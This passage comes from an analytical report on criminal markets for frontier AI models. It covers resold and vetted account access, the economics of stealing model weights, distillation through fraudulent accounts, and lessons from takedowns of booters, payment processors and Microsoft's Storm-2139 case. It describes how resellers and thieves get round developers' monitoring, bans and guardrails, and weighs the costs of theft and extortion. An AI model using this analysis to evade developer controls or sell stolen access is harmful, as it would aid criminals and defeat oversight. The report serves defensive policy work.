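| Customers of the reseller | 200 | 40 | 2% | $20,000 | $3,200,000 |
| Other unskilled attackers | 200 | 10 | 0.5% | $20,000 | $200,000 |

Total annual harm rises by 51%, to $8.15 million. The reseller used to cause $250,000 of harm a year and now adds $3 million through its customers, beyond what they would have caused anyway. A threat model that counts the reseller as one more skilled attacker therefore underestimates the reseller's harm by a factor of 12.

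The result depends heavily on the 2% success rate. If the agent lets customers make more attempts but doesn't improve their chances, they cause only $800,000 of harm and the total rises by about 6%. AISI's tests can't show whether the agent improves novices' chances, because they measure what a model does when experts set it up. A more useful test would give novices the products that criminals sell and count how many made any progress. Forum members' complaints suggest that until mid-2026 most beginners made none.

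Competition for the same weak targets would also reduce the increase in total harm. If half of the customers' successful attacks hit victims that another attacker in the table would have hit anyway, the increase falls from 51% to 21%.

The break-even rule limits the number of attempts in the long run, since customers who never make money should eventually stop paying. But unprofitable attacks can still do harm. The JadePuffer attacker may have had no way to collect a ransom, yet the victim's data was still gone. A reseller could also keep finding new customers to replace the disappointed ones, as Seattle's merchants did during the gold rush, and each group would do some damage before giving up.

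### Frequent crime and rare catastrophe

The same formula can estimate the expected harm from a disaster. Suppose that in any year one customer in 100,000 wants to cause $100 billion of damage and has a 1% chance of succeeding. A reseller with 200 customers then adds $2 million a year in expected harm, close to the $3 million from ordinary crime. But the disaster would happen about once in 50,000 years, so nobody could check the estimate by watching the reseller's customers. If one of the guesses is wrong by a factor of ten, the estimate becomes $200,000 or $20 million.

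In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks and rated 80 of them nationally significant (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). Government research estimates that cyberattacks cost British organisations £14.7 billion a year. That is serious damage, but it is far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A developer could therefore conclude that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even as resellers use it to increase everyday crime considerably.

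Most of this everyday crime needs no original research. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. An agent that couldn't solve anything like Zero Energy would still raise the number of attempts if it tried familiar methods against many more targets.

The NCSC's forecasts are also mostly about familiar attacks becoming more frequent. Its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* projects the threat to 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the agency judges that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but is highly likely to help them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the agency expects attackers to use AI to exploit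 known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

The annual review also judges it "highly likely" that by 2028 critical national infrastructure will face a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware. On the standard scale the NCSC uses, this phrase means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%. The forecast falls between the two categories because the attackers might only want money, but an attack on a power or fuel supplier could hurt far more people than those at the company.

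### Would criminal markets serve the worst customers?

Something similar has already happened without AI. On 7 May 2021, ransomware from the DarkSide programme hit Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the pipeline down for several days, and drivers emptied petrol stations across the south-east. DarkSide announced that its goal was to make money, not to create problems for society, and promised to check its affiliates' targets in future.

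About a week after the attack, the forum XSS banned adverts for ransomware programmes, and Exploit soon did the same. XSS's administrator complained about the attention ransomware was attracting. Both forums had provided escrow and arbitration for the ransomware trade, so the bans lost them business, but they acted out of self-interest.

A customer planning a catastrophe would be an even worse prospect for a seller than a ransomware affiliate. Such customers are rare and unlikely to buy regularly, and helping one could bring intelligence agencies after everyone involved. Most sellers who knew of the plan would probably refuse to sell.

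The forum bans on ransomware adverts in 2021 moved the trade more than they reduced it. Ransomware programmes recruited through their own websites, and a new forum, RAMP, opened that July to host the banned adverts. The bans covered only ransomware adverts, so brokers could go on selling network access. Less than three years later, Notchy used RAMP to complain about the Change Healthcare ransom.

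A seller can also refuse only the uses it knows about, and a buyer has no reason to reveal a plan that would frighten the seller. Someone who sells an API key doesn't learn what the buyer does with it. A relay's operator can read every request but has little reason to study thousands of them a day, and many steps in an attack look like ordinary security testing or programming.

How much a seller knows about a buyer's plans depends on what is being sold. The seller of a managed agent has to know the target, as DarkSide could have known its affiliates' targets, and so could refuse to attack a hospital or a pipeline. A seller of raw access could keep serving the same buyer without knowing the target. Criminals' self-interest therefore offers some protection against catastrophes that depend on a managed agent, but very little against those that require only general access to a model.

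### Restricted release

A developer can try to keep a dangerous capability out of the resale market by giving it to fewer people. Anthropic initially limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI keeps the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 for approved security users in the Daybreak programme and continues to monitor their use.

Restricting access makes it more valuable to resellers, but the price alone would not keep many people out. ReliaQuest saw one forum seller ask $600 for a vetted account, which twenty customers could share for $30 each.

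Losing vetted accounts would be a much bigger problem than losing ordinary ones. In the earlier example, a relay with 200 customers lost ten accounts a day and paid $20 to replace each one. At $600 each, the replacements would cost $6,000 a day, or about $900 a month per customer, assuming that many were for sale. A developer can also watch a few thousand vetted accounts far more closely than millions of ordinary ones, and it knows which organisation to call when an account is misused. Vetted access therefore suits a small group that uses one account quietly much better than it suits a mass-market relay.

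Some leaks are still likely. If each approved organisation has a 1% chance of losing control of its access in a year, a programme with 100 organisations has a 63% chance of at least one leak that year. A programme with 10,000 would average about 100 leaks a year. A smaller programme is safer in this respect but helps fewer defenders.

Contractors are another weak point. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that a small group had gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, and Anthropic said it was investigating. The group reportedly wanted to try unreleased models, not to attack anyone. The incident suggests that outsiders can gain access to a restricted model very early, but it is not evidence that anyone was selling access.

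Restricting access to a capable model delays misuse at best. AISI warns that access to capabilities developers now control may spread. Open-weight models are four to six months behind, so a restriction loses most of its effect within about half a year. Defenders can use that time to fix the flaws that the restricted model finds. Martin reported on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, and that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. That is consistent with defenders having had a head start, although the NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, starting that same month.

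In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, published the same day as the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advises all organisations to reconsider their risks, take unnecessary systems off the internet and patch the rest within hours instead of days. This advice works equally well whether an attacker uses a vetted account, a resold one or a downloaded model, so defenders don't need to know which criminals will use.

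## Whether criminals have reason to steal model weights

Every reseller of a frontier model depends on a developer who runs the model and can cut the reseller off. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer. But stolen weights are expensive to use and hard to sell. As of early December 2026, no one had publicly confirmed a case of criminals stealing weights from a frontier developer.

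### What a thief would gain

A thief who ran the weights on private hardware would avoid the developer's monitoring and bans, and could weaken the model's guardrails. The thief would also keep access if the developer retired the model, as OpenAI did with the models behind WolfGPT and DarkGPT.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, lists only two things a thief would need besides the weights. These are the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the design that determines how the weights fit together. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Training a model from scratch is far harder, and reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

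To a criminal, stolen weights are worth only the extra profit they bring over the next best tool. An operator whose agents keep running into guardrails and bans might solve that problem by buying a vetted account for a few hundred dollars.

The gain also shrinks with time, because open-weight models trail the frontier by only a few months and developers keep finding cheaper ways to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took $200 million worth of computing to train would take about $71 million worth a year later, even if chips got no cheaper.

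### How hard the theft would be

RAND sorts attackers into five categories by the people, time and money behind one operation. It pairs each category with a security level that would probably stop such an attacker.

| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | 1 |
| Professional opportunist | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | 2 |
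| Cybercrime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; an insider has fewer resources but already has access | Up to $1 million | 3 |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | 4 |
| Top state agency, highest priority | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion | 5 |

Level 3 therefore matters most for criminals. A developer at that level keeps the weights in a few central places, reduces the number of people with access to them, and requires those people to use software that hinders copying. It also maintains two independent layers of defence, in case one fails. RAND based the levels largely on interviews with about 30 experts, who disagreed over some details of level 3 and much more over levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously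 hinder a top state agency. RAND itself judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5.

Outsiders can't easily tell which level a developer has reached because, as Lisa Thiergart notes in the talk *Security*, developers don't state it publicly. She also says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, although she expects this to become less common. A thief needs only the worst-protected copy, so one on a laptop could make much of a developer's other security spending useless.

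In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard for Claude Opus 4 that is meant to protect against organised criminal groups, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework recommended roughly RAND's security level 2 for models that reach its cyber threshold, one level below what RAND considers necessary against a crime syndicate. Both statements are more than a year old, and neither shows how the companies' defences performed against an attacker.

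The size of the file helps the defender. RAND cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Copying two terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours. If the developer's hardware limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, it takes 185 days. RAND includes such limits in level 4. Some of its experts considered them very useful, but others thought they would fail to stop theft and would get in the way of legitimate work.

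The $1 million in RAND's table is an upper limit on what a syndicate spends, not an estimate of what stealing weights costs. If a syndicate spent all of it on an attempt with a 5% chance of success, each successful theft would cost $20 million on average. At Rapid7's average asking price for late 2024, the same $1 million would buy about 366 footholds in ordinary companies, most of which are presumably much easier to rob than an AI developer.

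Bribing an employee could be far cheaper than breaking in, and RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. But the gang would have to reveal its plan to someone who might report it. Any such theft would also draw the attention of intelligence agencies, which most criminals try hard to avoid.

### What it costs to run a stolen model

Suppose the stolen model is two trillion numbers of one byte each, or two terabytes in total. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip used in data centres, has up to 192 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold the model with about a terabyte left for the data it handles while running. Assuming each chip rents for $4 an hour, the hardware costs $64 an hour, or about $46,700 a month.

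GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168. For $46,700, a customer could buy about 278 such runs at the official price, or about 2,780 through a relay charging a tenth as much. Few crews have that much work for an agent. Running stolen weights would save money only for someone with very heavy use or many customers, so a single crew would mainly be paying to avoid guardrails and bans.

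The authorities could also find the hardware. The US telecommunications agency NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which makes legal demands to take them down more effective. A thief could use a hijacked cloud account instead. At $64 an hour, the bill would be about $1,500 a day, which is much less conspicuous than the $100,000 that some victims of LLMjacking have faced. But few companies have 16 such chips idle, and the thief would have to move the model whenever an account owner noticed.

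### Why copies are awkward to sell

Anyone who buys a copy of the weights can make more copies and sell them. Making a copy costs almost nothing, so competition between the thief and earlier buyers would push the price towards zero.

Customers who expect the price of stolen weights to fall have a reason to wait. Ronald Coase argued in 1972 that even a monopolist selling a durable product competes with its own future sales, because buyers who foresee a price cut won't pay the high price today. A thief selling weights is in a worse position, since buyers can also resell copies at a lower price.

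Suppose a crew could make an extra $50,000 a month with the stolen model and would spend $46,720 of it on hardware, leaving a profit of $3,280. If the crew expects free copies to appear in two months, buying now gains it only two months of profit, or $6,560. It would pay no more than that, however much the model cost to train.

A thief who sells model weights has no updates to charge for later, unlike someone who sells a crypter's source code. When the developer releases a better model, the thief has to steal that one too or lose customers.

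A seller would also have trouble proving that stolen weights are real. The seller could let customers question the model, but a relay to the developer's own service would give the same answers. Answers to forbidden questions would be slightly better evidence, though a jailbroken account or an altered open-weight model might produce those too. Buyers could be sure only after running the file, and by then they would have a copy. Escrow doesn't solve this, because a guarantor who checks the file would also have a copy, and so would anyone who later stole it from the guarantor.

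### Renting, ransom and a sale to a state

A thief who rents out access to a stolen model, instead of selling copies of the weights, avoids creating competitors. The service could also be more reliable than a relay, because no developer could close the account. But the thief would have to compete with cheap relays and with open-weight models that anyone can download.

If customers paid $500 a month for a frontier model without guardrails, the thief would need 94 of them to cover the hardware. To also recover $1 million in theft costs within six months, before open-weight models caught up, the thief would need 427 customers and monthly revenue of $213,500. WormGPT's known payment addresses received about $28,000 in almost two months. A stolen frontier model would be a much better product, but the business selling it would have to grow far larger than its predecessors to recover those costs.

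Advertising the service would also reveal the theft. The developer could buy a subscription and compare the answers with its own model's, much as researchers have done to catch dishonest relays. Police would then have a running server to look for, which the thief would have to keep online for months.

A thief could extort the developer without such a server. The ability to make unlimited copies would also help the thief, because the developer would be paying to prevent copying. The thief could easily prove possession by providing a sample for the developer to check against its own files. Ransomware groups often make claims with less evidence. In November 2026, The Gentlemen listed Nvidia on its extortion site and started a ten-day countdown without publishing any stolen files or technical evidence, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Faces Hack Claim From the Gentlemen Ransomware Gang* (2026).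 The listing did not mention model weights.

The developer, however, could never confirm that the thief had deleted every copy. Change Healthcare's experience suggests that promises of deletion are unreliable, since an affiliate still had the company's data after someone paid $22 million. A developer might still pay to keep its weights secret for a few months, because that would cover much of the period in which its model is ahead.

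Criminals can also hold a model to ransom without stealing a copy. *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a later campaign in which the JadePuffer attacker used ransomware built to destroy AI model files. The attacker doesn't have to transfer terabytes of data or pay for hardware. The threat is far greater for companies that have customised a model and kept no backup than for a frontier developer, which presumably has several backups.

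A state is the most natural buyer for the weights themselves. It could supply the hardware and protect the thief from arrest, and it would have its own reasons to keep the file secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that a thief who couldn't use stolen training methods could sell them to someone better equipped. But the states that could use a frontier model best are often those that could steal one themselves. If a government refuses to pay, a gang can't take it to forum arbitration, and the government can't be sure the gang won't sell to a rival as well.

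The table shows what the thief would need to earn from each option to recover $1 million per attempt. The chances of payment are invented.

| Way of making money | If the theft is certain to succeed | If one attempt in 20 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies at $6,560 each | 153 buyers | 3,049 buyers |
| Access at $500 a month, for six months | 427 customers | 6,761 customers, before paying for extra hardware |
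| Ransom, with a one-in-four chance of payment | $4 million | $80 million |
| Sale to a state, with a one-in-two chance of payment | $2 million | $40 million |

Thieves look very unlikely to profit from selling copies, because the price would collapse long before the 153rd sale. Renting out the model could be profitable only if the theft were fairly easy. A ransom or a sale to a state requires only one payment, which ransomware gangs already know how to negotiate. But if only one attempt in 20 succeeds, even a ransom as large as the one Change Healthcare paid would not cover the cost of the attempts.

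### Leaks and thefts so far

RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two. In 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked one of its models. In both cases the weights came from people outside the developer who had legitimate access, and they spread for free, as one would expect from the economics of copying. There is no sign that either leaker made money.

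The closest criminal case to weight theft came in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that a well-known, financially motivated group broke into Fireworks, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, and took billing information and credentials such as keys. Later that month, intruders reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider and obtained datasets and "other AI-related data".

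That phrase could include weights, but Fireworks didn't mention them. One affected customer, Notion, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, which nobody needs to steal. A customer's own altered version of such a model might be worth stealing, though mainly to a competitor or an extortionist. The stolen credentials may have been more useful, because thieves can use or sell them immediately.

The people who gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April reportedly used the model without obtaining its weights. Anyone who only wants to use a model can likewise buy resold access instead of stealing the weights.

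The lack of known thefts is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen weights than that states haven't. A gang that sells copies, rents access or demands a ransom has to tell somebody that it has the weights. A state that stole weights for its own use could keep the theft secret, and RAND's interviewees said the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

### Distillation as a substitute for theft

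A buyer who wants a frontier model's abilities can also train another model on its answers, which is called distillation. RAND counts this among 38 ways of attacking a model's weights, even though the weights never leave the developer. The American think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation, industrial espionage and better access to chips as ways China could catch up.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. They used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million requests and answers with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

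The companies bought access from commercial relays. One relay network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Across all the campaigns, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar requests aimed at one narrow skill.

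If an average exchange cost ten cents at official prices, 16 million exchanges would cost $1.6 million, or $160,000 through relays at a tenth of the price. Either figure is much less than $20 million for a successful theft, although the distiller must also pay to train the new model. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the companies kept distilling even though it broke Anthropic's terms because the expected cost was trivial compared with what they gained.

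Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, details attached to the requests, and reports from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic already supported restricting chip exports to China, and it also uses the campaigns to argue for those restrictions. In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

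That supports the claim that distillation happened, but doesn't show how much it helped. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much it helped before imposing new restrictions. Copying a model's answers may teach another model a narrow skill but not everything the original can do, whereas a thief with the weights would have the whole model.

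Most relay customers aren't distilling models, but their conversations may still end up as training data. Qian could not confirm a systematic trade in relay logs. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since alleged that Chinese labs used harvested user conversations as well as fake accounts. This makes a trade in logs more plausible, but the sellers and prices remain unknown.

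An ordinary criminal gang probably lacks the researchers and computing power to distil a frontier model well, but it may not need to. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all published open-weight models, so a gang can download whatever those models learned from Claude without paying for the theft or the training. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. These free models probably do more than any security measure to make stealing weights a poor investment for criminals.

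### What would make theft more attractive

Tighter access controls would make stolen weights more valuable if they made resold access scarce, but so far they have mostly sent customers to resellers. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found that Chinese users kept their access through relays, resellers and foreign intermediaries after American developers tightened their rules. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) reports that about six tenants of one Beijing office building sell access to Claude and ChatGPT for a living. While that trade continues, few people have a reason to steal weights just to use them.

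Effective controls would change this, especially for a model that developers gave only to vetted organisations. The thief's customers could not then use a relay instead, and might pay far more than $500 a month.

A wider gap between closed and open-weight models would give the thief longer to recover the cost. If the stolen model stayed ahead for two years instead of six months, the rental business would need 177 customers instead of 427 to recover $1 million. The gap could widen if Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights or could no longer distil American models. A successful campaign against distillation could therefore increase the incentive to steal weights.

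Cheaper chips would matter less, because hardware makes up only 22% of the thief's costs in the six-month rental example. The theft makes up the rest.

Making the theft itself cheaper would have the largest effect. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower attackers who have fewer resources. If agents gave one person with $10,000 the same 5% chance of success as a syndicate with $1 million, the average cost of a successful theft would fall from $20 million to $200,000. A ransom demand with a one-in-four chance of being paid would then need to be only $800,000 to cover that cost.

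RAND's levels are based on the assumption that a lone professional is much less capable than a syndicate. If an agent closes that gap, a developer at level 2 could become vulnerable to people it used to be able to stop, even though its defences hadn't changed. Developers can use agents to find their weaknesses first, but they have to protect every copy of the weights because a thief needs only one.

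## What past takedowns suggest about where to intervene

Criminals have little reason to steal model weights while resold access is cheap, so disrupting the trade means targeting resellers and their suppliers. Police and companies have been closing other criminal services for more than a decade, and researchers have measured the effects.

### Closing services that rent out attacks

The best measurements of takedowns concern booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks flood a website or home connection with so much traffic that it stops working. A month's subscription typically costs $10 to $20, and customers often use it to knock an opponent out of an online game. Like AI resellers, booters sell cheap subscriptions to many people with little technical skill.

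Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, examined police action against booters between 2016 and 2019. They counted attacks with decoy machines that attackers mistook for servers they could bounce traffic off. They also collected the attack totals that many booters publish to impress customers. Attacks vary with the school holidays and were growing by about 1% a week, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The researchers instead fitted a model of this form:

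log(expected attacks in a week) = baseline + growth trend + seasonal effect + effect of the intervention

The estimated effect of the FBI's action in December 2018 was −0.393, meaning that attacks fell to about 67.5% (e^−0.393) of the number expected without it. The table's last column multiplies each drop by its duration to give the number of normal weeks' worth of attacks that didn't happen.

| Event | Drop in attacks | Duration | Normal weeks' worth of attacks avoided |
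|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: HackForums closes its section for booters | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| December 2017: a court sentences a teenager over the booter vDOS | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| April 2018: police take down Webstresser, the largest booter | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| October 2018: a court sentences an author of the Mirai botnet, amid other police action | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

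Taking down the largest booter achieved much less than closing the forum section where many booters advertised. HackForums' owner closed the section after a phone call with an FBI agent. Customers lost a place to find and compare booters, and a replacement forum never grew nearly as large.

The table probably makes police action look more effective overall than it was. Collier and colleagues looked for unusual drops in attacks and then matched them to events, so the table omits actions that weren't followed by a clear drop. They conclude that court cases have no consistent effect. The large drop in October 2018 came when several other things were disrupting the market.

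A second study of the December 2018 action, *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), used traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly resumed business at a new web address.

### The larger takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. It seized another 13 the following May. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. They worked with the police and ran the warning page shown on the seized sites, so they could count visitors directly.

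Of the 48 booters, 23 never came back, and the other 25 returned after a median of 19 hours. All 11 booters affected by the second wave returned, including nine that had also been through the first. Their operators had become better prepared. The median time between registering a new domain and getting the site working fell from eight hours to two. The share of seized domains registered in the United States also fell, from 88% to 69%, which made more of them harder for the FBI to seize.

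A takedown can ruin a particular seller without doing much to reduce crime. The booter sites that returned after the first wave of takedowns drew 80% to 90% fewer visits than the seized ones had, but the total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and new small ones opened.

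Even the six-week drop may be partly seasonal. Vu and colleagues estimate that the first wave cut attacks by 20% to 40%, depending on the dataset. In one dataset, they estimate a drop of 39%, but also one of 37% at Christmas a year earlier, when there was no takedown. Another dataset shows no significant drop that earlier Christmas, so the takedown probably did have some effect. The second wave, in May, had no clear effect on attacks.

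Booters also resell each other's services. Some are only shopfronts that automatically pass customers' orders to a larger booter, much as a small AI reseller may buy from a relay. Ten of the seized booters received 97% of these orders. If the AI trade has similar wholesalers, closing one could disrupt many sellers that look independent, at least until they found another supplier.

### Cutting off payment

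In 2010 a great deal of spam advertised medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, in *Click Trajectories*, worked out what a seller needed to turn a click into a sale. They collected almost a billion web addresses from three months of spam, and made more than 100 purchases to find out who hosted the sites, shipped the goods and handled the money. They argue that defenders should judge a target by the damage its loss does to the seller:

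damage = cost of a replacement + revenue lost while finding one

Sellers could buy domains for as little as $1 and replace servers easily, but replacing a bank was hard. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam. A seller who lost a bank needed at least five days to arrange a new account for card payments, and could lose money that the old provider had held back.

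Suppose an AI relay has 200 customers who each pay $60 a month, or about $400 a day altogether. Losing its domain and returning 19 hours later on a new $1 domain would cost it about $318. Losing its payment account for five days and forfeiting $5,000 would cost it $7,000. But if 80% of its customers never follow it to the new domain, it also loses $320 a day, and after 22 days that loss would exceed the $7,000. Visits to the booters that returned fell by about 80%, though paying customers may be more loyal than visitors.

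Microsoft tried to disrupt payments for pirated software in November 2011. Investigators bought the software, identified the bank that took the money, and complained through the card network. Savage (2013) reports that 90% of the programmes selling such software closed, and that new ones quickly did too. Affiliates still in business refused to sell Microsoft's products.

A similar campaign against online pharmacies was less thorough and did less damage. Researchers kept ordering from both software sellers and pharmacies to see what happened when a payment account went out of use. When no complaint had been made about the account, later orders failed in 18% of cases for both kinds of seller. After a complaint, they failed in six of 16 cases for software but only four of 32 for medicines. Most of the pharmacies had moved to another bank.

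Pharmacies also disguised their card payments as sales of cosmetics or groceries. Some demanded photo ID from customers to keep investigators out, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were now going through. McCoy (2016) describes how counterfeiters' payment processors shared blacklists of suspected test buyers. These defences help sellers survive but also turn away real customers.

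Sellers on criminal forums mostly take cryptocurrency, so there is no bank to complain to. But relying on cryptocurrency limits whom they can serve. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of vDOS's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin, according to a study that Collier and colleagues cite. vDOS probably stayed profitable anyway.

Relays for Chinese customers depend on ordinary payment apps, which are as concentrated as the card networks, but an American developer has much less influence over those apps than Microsoft had over Visa. The developer may do better to monitor the payments it receives, because resellers who buy subscriptions in bulk need cards that it accepts.

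### Arrests, warnings and damaged trust

Seizing a website leaves its operator free to open another. Arresting the operator can prevent this, but it also helps competitors, and someone else can often take over the business. Damaging a service's reputation gives customers and partners a reason to leave even if the service keeps running.

Police combined these methods in a joint operation against LockBit in 2024. LockBit resurfaced a week later, which was enough time to set up servers but not to regain affiliates' trust. LockBit, which began asking new affiliates for deposits, is no longer the largest ransomware programme. This suggests that the operation did lasting damage to LockBit but not to ransomware as a whole, since affiliates could move to other programmes.

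Operation Endgame, which European and North American police began in 2024, targeted malware that gives intruders their first foothold. Companies can also attack such malware through the civil courts. Microsoft has obtained a temporary order against domains connected with Amadey and StealC, two programs that criminals use to infect computers and steal logins. Losing the domains can cut criminals off from infected computers, but it doesn't clean the computers. Vu and colleagues note that millions of machines were still infected years after defenders took over the domains of Conficker, one of the largest botnets. Stolen logins, including those for AI accounts, also keep working after a raid or domain takeover until they expire or somebody cancels them.

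The number of servers seized in a raid measures police activity but doesn't tell us how much harder it became to buy a foothold. If raids make footholds scarce, brokers' prices should rise. Rapid7's average prices can't be used to test this because the forums it sampled changed. Researchers would need to track prices on the same forums before and after a raid.

The arrest of the suspected XSS administrator in July 2025 damaged members' trust more directly. He allegedly judged disputes and guaranteed deals, so members lost the person who could make cheats repay them. They also had reason to fear that police now held their messages. When the forum reopened, their balances were empty and they had no reason to trust its administrator.

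Suppose a foothold costs $3,000 and is worth $5,000 to the buyer. Without a guarantor to hold the money in escrow, the purchase makes sense only if the seller is more than 60% likely to deliver. Buyers can probably expect that from an established broker but not from an unknown one. Attacks on escrow therefore hurt newcomers most and push trade towards people who already know each other, which makes it harder for police and researchers to monitor.

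Attacks on escrow would have little effect on relays, which mostly don't use it, and more on criminals who use agents to break into networks and sell the access.

From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency tried to deter customers by buying Google adverts that warned people in Britain searching for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets grew faster than before. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but growth resumed within months of their ending. The comparison with the United States makes this better evidence than most, although something else could have changed in Britain at the same time.

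Before the 2022 takedown, the agency also set up fake booters that warned people who registered. They received about 7,000 visits in two months. Traffic soon died away, but forum members later expressed more fear of arrest than they had five years earlier. *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary by Vu and colleagues on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, describes the goal as "ensuring the market never feels stable again".

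Fake relays run by police could frighten criminals more, because a relay's operator can read every request. But police would mostly collect ordinary customers' private work, which has nothing to do with crime. Adverts warning that strangers can read everything sent through a relay would avoid this problem, and might also deter people who don't care about breaking a developer's terms.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

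The closest precedent for action against AI resellers is Microsoft's lawsuit over the network it calls Storm-2139. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources, used them to reach AI services, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden content. Much of that content was nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

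Microsoft divides the network into people who created the tools, people who adapted and sold them, and users. The court let Microsoft seize a website the operation depended on. When the legal papers became public in January 2025, members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, and some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. Several suspected members emailed those lawyers to blame somebody else. One email accused a rival proxy, which had more than 3,500 users, of stealing keys.

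In February, Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft had also identified two people in the United States but didn't name them, to protect possible criminal investigations. Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* still listed seven unnamed defendants. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* says the six people Microsoft had identified were all among the original ten. These are allegations in a civil case.

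Microsoft says the reaction shows that legal action can have "a powerful deterrent impact". The emails are good evidence that members were frightened and stopped trusting each other, but weak evidence that the case deterred anyone outside the group.

Other operators carried on during the same weeks. Sysdig was watching proxies that give users access to AI models through pools of keys. One operator added DeepSeek's R1 model the day after its release on 20 January 2025, and another proxy held 55 DeepSeek keys. In 2026, Okta's *Free tokens for sale* found resellers still selling Claude below the official price, and Google was still investigating thefts of AI access.

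The trade therefore continued, though it isn't clear whether the same people returned to it. Microsoft could help answer that by publishing how many stolen keys it saw in use each week before and after the seizure. Without those counts, nobody can compare the lawsuit's effect with that of the booter takedowns.

The case does show that a company can act quickly without waiting for an arrest. Microsoft seized the website within about a month of suing, before it knew the defendants' names. It could also keep investigating afterwards, and it got new information from the panic over the lawsuit.

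### Comparing the targets

The AI trade has more places to intervene than the booter trade did, and the table compares seven of them. Its entries are judgements based on the investigations and takedowns so far, and the replacement times are especially rough.

| Target | How concentrated | How fast criminals can replace it | Who can act | Who else is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | Very little; they leak from thousands of computers and companies | At once, if the seller has spares | Account owners, developers, cloud providers | Owners who have to log in again |
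| Bulk accounts | Somewhat; one supplier can serve many relays | Within days, unless a developer closes many at once | Developers, phone and card companies | Honest new customers who face more checks |
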